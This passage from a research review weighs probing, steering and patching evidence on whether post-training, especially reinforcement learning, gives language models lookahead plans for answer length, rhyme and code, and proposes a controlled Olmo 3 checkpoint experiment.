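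The account of the post-trained model's plan also has a problem. Nainani and colleagues trace the plan to a feature at the word "find" in "Write a function to find the nth tetrahedral number". At that point, the model has not read what kind of number it must calculate, so the feature cannot represent a plan for this formula, even if suppressing it changes the result. Features closer to the formula might represent such a plan, but the example shows that the criteria can label a feature as a plan when it is not one. The appendix also lists the suppressed token as "1", not "2", and the program already contains "1" a few lines earlier.

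The other problem is to find the largest number that can be made from a list of digits, such as 321 from 1, 2 and 3. The post-trained model wrote code that sorts the digits, then joins them in reverse order. Before it wrote the first word of this code, "digits", some of its features promoted "sort". When the researchers suppressed these features, the model wrote a program that only looked for the largest single digit. The base model failed in the same way. According to Nainani and colleagues, its target was "max" and it had no features for the right target.

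"Refinement" is a doubtful description of this case. If only the post-trained model planned to sort the digits, then tuning created that plan, even if the base model could make others. "Max" may not have been a plan, because the failed program begins with a variable called "max_num", and the "max" features could have just been predicting the next token. The researchers could have tested the base model by adding the features for "sort". If it had then solved the problem, this would have shown that it could carry out the plan but did not select it on its own.

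### How strong is the case for refinement?

Nainani and colleagues chose only problems that the post-trained model had solved, so its perfect score is not evidence about its planning. The base model could equal that score but not beat it. A fairer comparison would include problems that the base model solves and the post-trained model does not.

That selection does not explain why all of the base model's failures were on planned problems. If its six failures had been equally likely to fall on any of the 24 problems, the probability that all of them would be among the 13 planned ones is

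C(13, 6) / C(24, 6) = 1,716 / 134,596 ≈ 0.013.

Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the result is fragile. If the base model had also failed one improvised problem, the probability would have been about 0.06. The calculation also assumes the labels are correct and excludes the 36 problems that the researchers could not classify.

The planned problems may be harder. Finding a formula or a sorting method is probably harder than writing a program in which each step follows from the last. Longer programs would also give the search more chances to find a plan and the base model more chances to make a mistake. Researchers could check this by giving both groups of problems to unrelated models of similar ability. If those models also did worse on the planned group, difficulty would explain much of the gap.

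The choice of features could also favour the conclusion that tuning does not create planning. Nainani and colleagues took their features from *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a published collection that covers only the base version of the two-billion-parameter model. The search might therefore have missed any planning feature that tuning created. In addition, Lieberum and colleagues trained the features on outputs taken after a normalisation step in each layer, while Nainani and colleagues describe using them on outputs taken before that step. If that description is accurate, the mismatch could have distorted the results for both the base and tuned versions.

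Some evidence supports using base-model features on a post-trained model. *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) found that they worked well for Mistral-7B and a small Qwen model, but not for an earlier two-billion-parameter Gemma, whose weights had changed unusually much in tuning. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) tested features from the Gemma Scope collection on both versions of Gemma-2-2B. Replacing the model's activations with reconstructions from these features raised the prediction loss by 0.863 in the base model and 0.886 in the post-trained one. The features therefore fit both versions about equally well on average, but the test used web text rather than code, and an average could hide a few missing features that matter for planning.

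Tuning does seem to add some features to this model. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) learned a single set of features from the activations of the base and post-trained versions at one middle layer. Some features were specific to the post-trained version, including ones for false information, personal questions and several kinds of refusal. Minder and colleagues also found that an earlier version of their method had wrongly labelled many shared features as new, so such comparisons can overstate the effect of tuning as well.

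A better test would repeat the search for plans using features learned from both the base and post-trained models. If a feature for "sort" appeared only in the post-trained model and suppressing it spoiled the program, that would be good evidence that tuning had created a plan. If the feature existed in both models but the base model did not activate it, "refinement" would be a fair description of what tuning did.

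## Whether reinforcement learning or other post-training makes the difference

Most of the comparisons so far are between a base model and a finished assistant, so they measure the combined effect of all post-training. The models' training histories narrow down the possible causes of a difference a little, and a few other studies look more closely at one kind of training.

### How developers trained the compared models

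The table gives the main stages that followed pretraining. In distillation, a model learns to match the next-token probabilities of a larger model.

| Post-trained model | What researchers compared | Main training stages | Reinforcement learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Six attributes | Supervised fine-tuning, then RLHF | Yes |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Six attributes | Supervised fine-tuning, then preference training and RLHF | Yes |
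| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | Six attributes | Instruction tuning, probably with DPO | Probably not |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | Six attributes | Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, partly on new answers that a reward model ranked | Depends on the definition |
| Gemma 2 | Rhyme, grammar and code | Supervised fine-tuning, then RLHF | Yes |
| Gemma 3 | Rhyme and grammar | Distillation, then reinforcement learning | Yes |
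| Qwen3, up to 14B | Rhyme and grammar | Mainly distillation | Not directly |

None of these pairs can separate instruction tuning from reinforcement learning, because none includes a checkpoint between the two. A pair with no reinforcement learning could still show whether a gain occurs without it, and Dong and colleagues' Mistral pair comes closest to this. Mistral AI's *la plateforme*, a product announcement, describes the company's instruct models as trained with efficient fine-tuning and direct preference optimization. The description covers several models together, so it does not establish how the company trained this one.

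The Mistral pair had the smallest gap in length scores on UltraChat (0.19), but its gap of 0.22 on AlpacaEval was close to the gap of 0.24 in both Llama pairs. Much of the gain in length scores may therefore be possible without reinforcement learning.

However, Dong and colleagues list Mistral-7B-v0.1 as the base model, while Mistral AI tuned the instruct model from Mistral-7B-v0.2, according to the company's *Model Card for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2*. Some of the gap between the two Mistral models could come from the newer base.

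The same list links Llama-3-8B-Instruct to the weights of Llama-2-7B, an older base model. This is probably a copying error, because the length scores for the two models differ widely.

The post-trained Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters were much better than their base versions at choosing between "is" and "are", although Qwen trained them mainly by distillation. A model can therefore make that gain without receiving rewards for its own answers. But Qwen had used reinforcement learning on the larger teacher models, so the smaller ones may have acquired its effects through distillation.

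### Short-range prediction before and after RLHF

Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version using linear probes like those in *Future Lens*. The probes used layer 28 of 32 to predict the tokens one, two and three places beyond the next one. When each probe predicted text that its own model had generated, the chat model's probes were more accurate than the base model's.

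Li and colleagues attribute this to the chat model's more predictable text. On their own output, RLHF models assign their top choice for the next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for base models. On text written by people, RLHF models spread their probability slightly more widely than base models do, so they are not more confident in general.

The study also used each model's activations to predict the other model's text, as in the two-by-two control. The base model's activations predicted the chat model's text better than the reverse. Li and colleagues suggest that the chat model may contain a subset of the base model's information. But the highest possible score differs between the two texts, and the chat model's text is easier for any predictor. A better test would compare the two models' activations on the same text. The researchers plot this comparison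 but do not discuss it.

They also argue that RLHF models write from an "implicit blueprint". They sampled 100 answers to each of 80 prompts, and on average the most common phrase of ten words or so appeared in 60 of the 100. This shows the answers have become more alike, but a model could still produce the shared phrases one token at a time, without representing them in advance.

The study also does not isolate reinforcement learning. It does not probe a model whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning, and in some of its other tests it treats Tülu 2 as an RLHF model, although the last stage of that model's training was DPO.

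### Rewarding a model for meeting a target length

If reinforcement learning can teach a model to plan the length of its answer, a reward for length should be a direct way to do it. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LARFT*, trained models on 8,732 prompts that each asked for an exact number of words, from 10 to 4,000. For an answer of L words and a target of c words, the reward was

R = max(0, 1 − |L − c| / c).

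An answer of 150 words to a request for 200 would score 0.75. The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to each prompt, here four. It then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

LARFT adds a second task, in which the model receives an answer it has just written, along with an instruction to count the words, and learns the correct count through supervised training. The task's weight starts at 0.01 and falls to zero by the end of training.

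Zhang and colleagues then probed three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: the starting model, one trained with the length reward alone, and one trained with LARFT. Each version answered 100 prompts in Chinese or English, with target lengths between 128 and 512 words. Linear probes predicted the answer's actual length from each of the 28 layers, at the first and last generated tokens.

At the first token, the early layers of all three versions were almost useless for predicting length. The correlations rose sharply around layer 10, and LARFT's were the highest. At the last token, predictions were already good at layer 2, and LARFT's were the best overall. The paper plots these correlations but doesn't list their values, so the exact size of LARFT's lead is unclear.

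The last-token result can be explained without planning, because the answer is already complete at that point. Moon and colleagues also found that the second layer of a model contains an accurate count of the tokens written so far.

The first-token result looks more like planning, but every prompt states the target length, so a probe could predict the response length just by decoding that target from the activations. Its predictions would be more accurate for a model that follows its targets more closely, even if all three versions represented the target equally well.

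The table shows estimates of how large this effect could be. The middle column gives each version's average deviation from the target on LIFEBench, the benchmark that supplied the prompts. The last column gives the correlation that a probe would reach using only the target. This estimate assumes that targets are spread evenly between 128 and 512 words and that errors are normally distributed around the target.

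| Version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Average deviation from target | Correlation from reading only the target |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.0% | 0.64 |
| Length reward alone | 17.2% | 0.84 |
| LARFT | 10.8% | 0.92 |

The deviations come from a wider range of targets than the probes used, so the estimates are rough. Even so, LARFT could have a clear lead just because it follows the targets more closely. To look for planning beyond this, researchers could probe for how far each answer will miss its target. They could also remove the targets from the prompts and test whether the lead remains.

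The sample of 100 prompts is also small. At that size, an observed correlation of 0.80 has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.72 to 0.86, so modest differences between versions could be noise.

### The reward or the counting task?

Both versions received the length reward, so LARFT's advantage over the version trained with that reward alone must come from the counting task, or from practising both tasks together.

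Behavioural tests suggest that combining word-counting practice with a reward for meeting length targets works better than either alone. When Zhang and colleagues trained models only to count words, the models' ability to meet length targets barely changed. Qwen2.5-3B's score went from 46.0 to 46.8, and Llama-3.2-3B's from 40.9 to 40.7. Counting practice followed by the length reward gave scores 3.93 points higher on average than the reward alone. LARFT, which trains both tasks at once, scored another 2.95 points higher on average.

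Zhang and colleagues did not probe the models that had only practised counting. Counting practice might make length easier to read from the activations without helping the model control it, and probing those models could have tested this.

Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning had opposite effects on how well Qwen2.5-7B controlled the length of its answers. Supervised training on the length data lowered its LIFEBench score from 53.84 to 30.05, while reinforcement learning with the length reward raised it to 70.94. Zhang and colleagues suggest that long answers dominated the supervised loss, and that the model saw no examples of answers that missed their targets. They did not probe the supervised version either, so it is unclear whether its worse control of length reflects weaker information about length.

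Zhang and colleagues describe their starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as supervised fine-tuned, but Qwen had already trained it with reinforcement learning. Their experiment therefore measures the effect of further reinforcement learning with a new reward, not the effect of introducing reinforcement learning.

### Looking ahead in long chains of reasoning

Models that reason at length have much more text to plan. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied two such models on 12 tasks. The first was Qwen3-32B, whose post-training included reinforcement learning for reasoning. The second was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which the researchers trained further with GRPO on 48,000 problems, rewarding the right answer and the right format. The Qwen2.5 model's reasoning averaged about 1,300 characters per problem, compared with about 10,600 for Qwen3-32B.

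Small nonlinear probes used the activation at each token of the reasoning to predict the reasoning's total length, the final answer and the next few tokens. Length predictions made at the start of the reasoning were unreliable on most tasks for both models.

The 7-billion-parameter model gave much better length predictions on two tasks. In Parity, the model decides whether a given digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. In Subsum, it finds the largest sum from a list of numbers without using two neighbours. The model solves both by working through the input item by item, so longer inputs lead to longer reasoning. A probe can therefore predict the length of the reasoning by detecting the length of the input, without detecting a plan.

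In the third task, Cycle, the model receives a shuffled list of connections and must determine whether a path links two points. It follows the path from the first point, so the length of its reasoning depends on how far it has to go. Predictions were poor on this task, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the shortcut explains the success on Parity and Subsum.

The shortcut is weaker in Cycle but remains, because a longer list allows longer paths. The researchers generated lists of 4 to 100 connections. Half of the problems have a single loop with two randomly chosen points, and the other half have two separate loops of equal size. If the model writes one step per connection, the number of connections alone should correlate at about 0.77 with the number of steps. A probe would need to beat this correlation to show that the model had worked out anything about the path in advance.

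The final answer also became readable late. With one digit left to count in Parity, the probe on the 7-billion-parameter model gave the right answer a probability of 0.51, no better than guessing. After the last digit, the probability was 0.97. This is good evidence that the model had not computed the answer in advance, but weaker evidence that it had no plan for reaching the answer, since a model could represent the procedure of counting every digit without knowing the total.

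On simpler tasks, such as commonsense questions, the probes had some success predicting the answer early. But on almost all tasks, these early predictions were right less often than Qwen3-32B's own answers when it skipped the reasoning. Xu and colleagues think this suggests that the early activations hold a rough impression of the answer rather than the result of a hidden chain of reasoning.

Dong and colleagues' probes were much more successful at predicting the number of reasoning steps, but in far shorter solutions. Xu and colleagues' results suggest that this success does not extend to reasoning thousands of tokens long. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, a related 2025 study, found that linear probes could estimate how much of its reasoning a model had completed, but that the signal was weaker in long traces.

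Reinforcement learning for correct answers does not guarantee that a model represents the length of its reasoning early on. Xu and colleagues did not probe a base version of either of their models, or a checkpoint from before reinforcement learning, so their results cannot show whether reinforcement learning helped. They treat the model they trained themselves as an upper bound on planning because its training included these tasks. But its rewards depended only on the answer and the format, so anticipating length was not directly rewarded.

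Upcoming tokens were easier to predict in that model than in Qwen3-32B, especially on tasks with a regular procedure. Its reasoning on those tasks follows a fixed pattern, which would help a probe even if the model planned no further ahead than Qwen3-32B. The two models also differ in size and family.

### Evidence from successive checkpoints

The Olmo and Tülu families have public checkpoints from successive stages of post-training, and comparing these would avoid most of these problems. But studies that probe for future output at each stage are hard to find, as are studies that do so for both a reasoning model and its own base model. The closest available evidence concerns information in the prompt rather than future output.

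Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, gave OLMo-2-7B a list assigning a task to each of several names, followed by distracting text, and then asked for the task assigned to one of the names. They tested whether a linear probe could identify the right task from the activation at the end of the prompt.

The base model made 194 mistakes in 400 trials. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the number to 58, DPO to 49 and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to 48. Probe accuracy rose from 0.787 in the base model to 0.953 after supervised fine-tuning, then stayed about level. Nearly all the improvement therefore came before reinforcement learning.

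Other measurements on Olmo models follow the same pattern. Karouzos and colleagues found a loss of diversity in Olmo 3's assistant versions, and most of it came from supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning also accounted for most of the improvement in probes that detect whether a statement is true. If probes for length or rhyme also depend mainly on how regular the answers are and how easy the activations are to read, they should improve most at this stage too.

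That remains a prediction, because Ravulapalli and Chadha's experiment does not test lookahead. The probe's target is a word already in the prompt and is also the next word the model should write.

They also followed a version of Olmo 3 through reinforcement learning on code, starting directly from the base model. The accuracy of a probe trained only on the base model's activations fell from 0.864 to 0.714, but when new probes were trained at each checkpoint, accuracy fell only to 0.792. About half of the apparent loss therefore came from using an outdated probe. A study of lookahead that trained its probe at one stage and applied it to the others could overstate a loss in the same way.

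### What reinforcement learning adds to fine-tuning

Even a clean comparison of checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning would not show what caused any difference in planning, because reinforcement learning changes both the answers the model learns from and how it learns from them.

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) analyses reinforcement learning in a small network that finds paths through a graph. In a simple form of the method, a correct path earns a reward of one and any other path earns zero, with no penalty for drifting from the original model. The loss at each step is then the same as that of supervised fine-tuning on the correct paths the model has just generated.

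The advantage of reinforcement learning over ordinary fine-tuning then comes from exploration. As the model improves, it finds correct paths that were missing from its original training data and learns from them. If the same holds in language models, any new lookahead might come from these new examples, and ordinary fine-tuning on them could produce it too.

The equivalence holds only partly for GRPO. If two of four answers are correct, GRPO gives the correct ones a weight of +1 and the others a weight of −1, so the model also learns to avoid its mistakes, which supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers does not teach.

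Wang, Shen and colleagues also show that, in their setting, the model's outputs keep getting less varied even after it solves every training problem. A penalty for drifting from the original model preserves variety but can reduce accuracy. In a language model, a similar loss of variety would raise the limit on how accurately a probe could predict sampled answers. Probe scores could then keep rising during reinforcement learning after the model stops improving at the task.

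### A decisive experiment

A convincing test would use a single model family and change one part of training at a time. Olmo 3 is a good candidate because it has public checkpoints for the base model, all three later training stages, and the RL-Zero branch.

The released checkpoints would show when a change occurs. To find its cause, researchers could make four copies of the supervised checkpoint and train each on the same prompts for the same number of updates:

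| Training | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| GRPO with a reward for correct answers | The full effect of reinforcement learning |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers that the first copy generated | The effect of the new answers alone |
| GRPO with random rewards | The effect of training on the model's own answers when the rewards carry no information |
| More supervised fine-tuning on the original data | The effect of extra training |

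If the first two copies developed the same lookahead, the new answers would be enough to explain it. If only the first did, the negative weights on poor answers would probably be the cause. Repeating each run with several random seeds would show how much the results vary by chance.

Researchers could also start reinforcement learning at different points in pretraining to see whether it needs existing lookahead to build on. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses reinforcement learning with random rewards to study what models can do. The 37 OLMo-2-7B checkpoints in its main mathematics experiment would be suitable starting points, since they come from both pretraining and the mid-training phase that follows it.

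Every model should receive identical prompts. The attributes should include answer length, number of reasoning steps and rhyme, because post-training may affect them differently.

Researchers should then train a new probe for every combination of activations and answers. Using the four main checkpoints extends the two-by-two control to 16 combinations, with the same text-only baseline and repeated sampling of answers.

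The experiment would need far more prompts than the LARFT study used. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between correlations of 0.70 and 0.75 at the usual 5 percent significance threshold, it would need about 1,400 test prompts for each model. Using the same prompts for every model should reduce that number.

Patching would test whether the models use what the probes find. For length, researchers could pair questions of similar difficulty that reliably receive answers of different lengths, then copy the activations from the end of one prompt into the other. They could score the result as

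(patched length − original length) / (source length − original length).

If answers to the original question average 200 tokens, answers to the source question average 300, and patched answers average 240, the score is 0.4. The score is a fraction of the natural difference, so researchers can compare it between models whose answers differ in length. Swaps between questions with equally long answers would show how much patching changes length by accident.

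Rhyme is better than length for testing backward planning. Researchers could repeat the steering experiments at the line break for each checkpoint, with a separate model completing the lines.

Researchers could interpret the probe scores for any two checkpoints as in the two-by-two control. Changes from stage to stage, and in the effects of patching, would point to further explanations:

| Result | Most likely explanation |
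|---|---|
| Scores rise after supervised fine-tuning and then stay level | Reinforcement learning is not the main cause |
| Each model's activations do best on its own answers, and the advantage grows after reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning adds information about the model's own answers |
| Probe scores rise but patching effects stay the same | The information is easier to read, but the model does not use it more |
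| Patching effects rise while probe scores stay the same | The model makes more use of information it already had |

Reinforcement learning could leave the activations at the end of the prompt almost unchanged and instead alter how later positions use them. Most studies could easily miss this because they intervene only after a probe has found a difference. To test for it, researchers could copy the end-of-prompt activations from the supervised checkpoint into the model after reinforcement learning, using the same prompt. If the later model still wrote answers of its usual length, the change would probably lie in how it uses those activations or in what it reads from earlier positions in the prompt.
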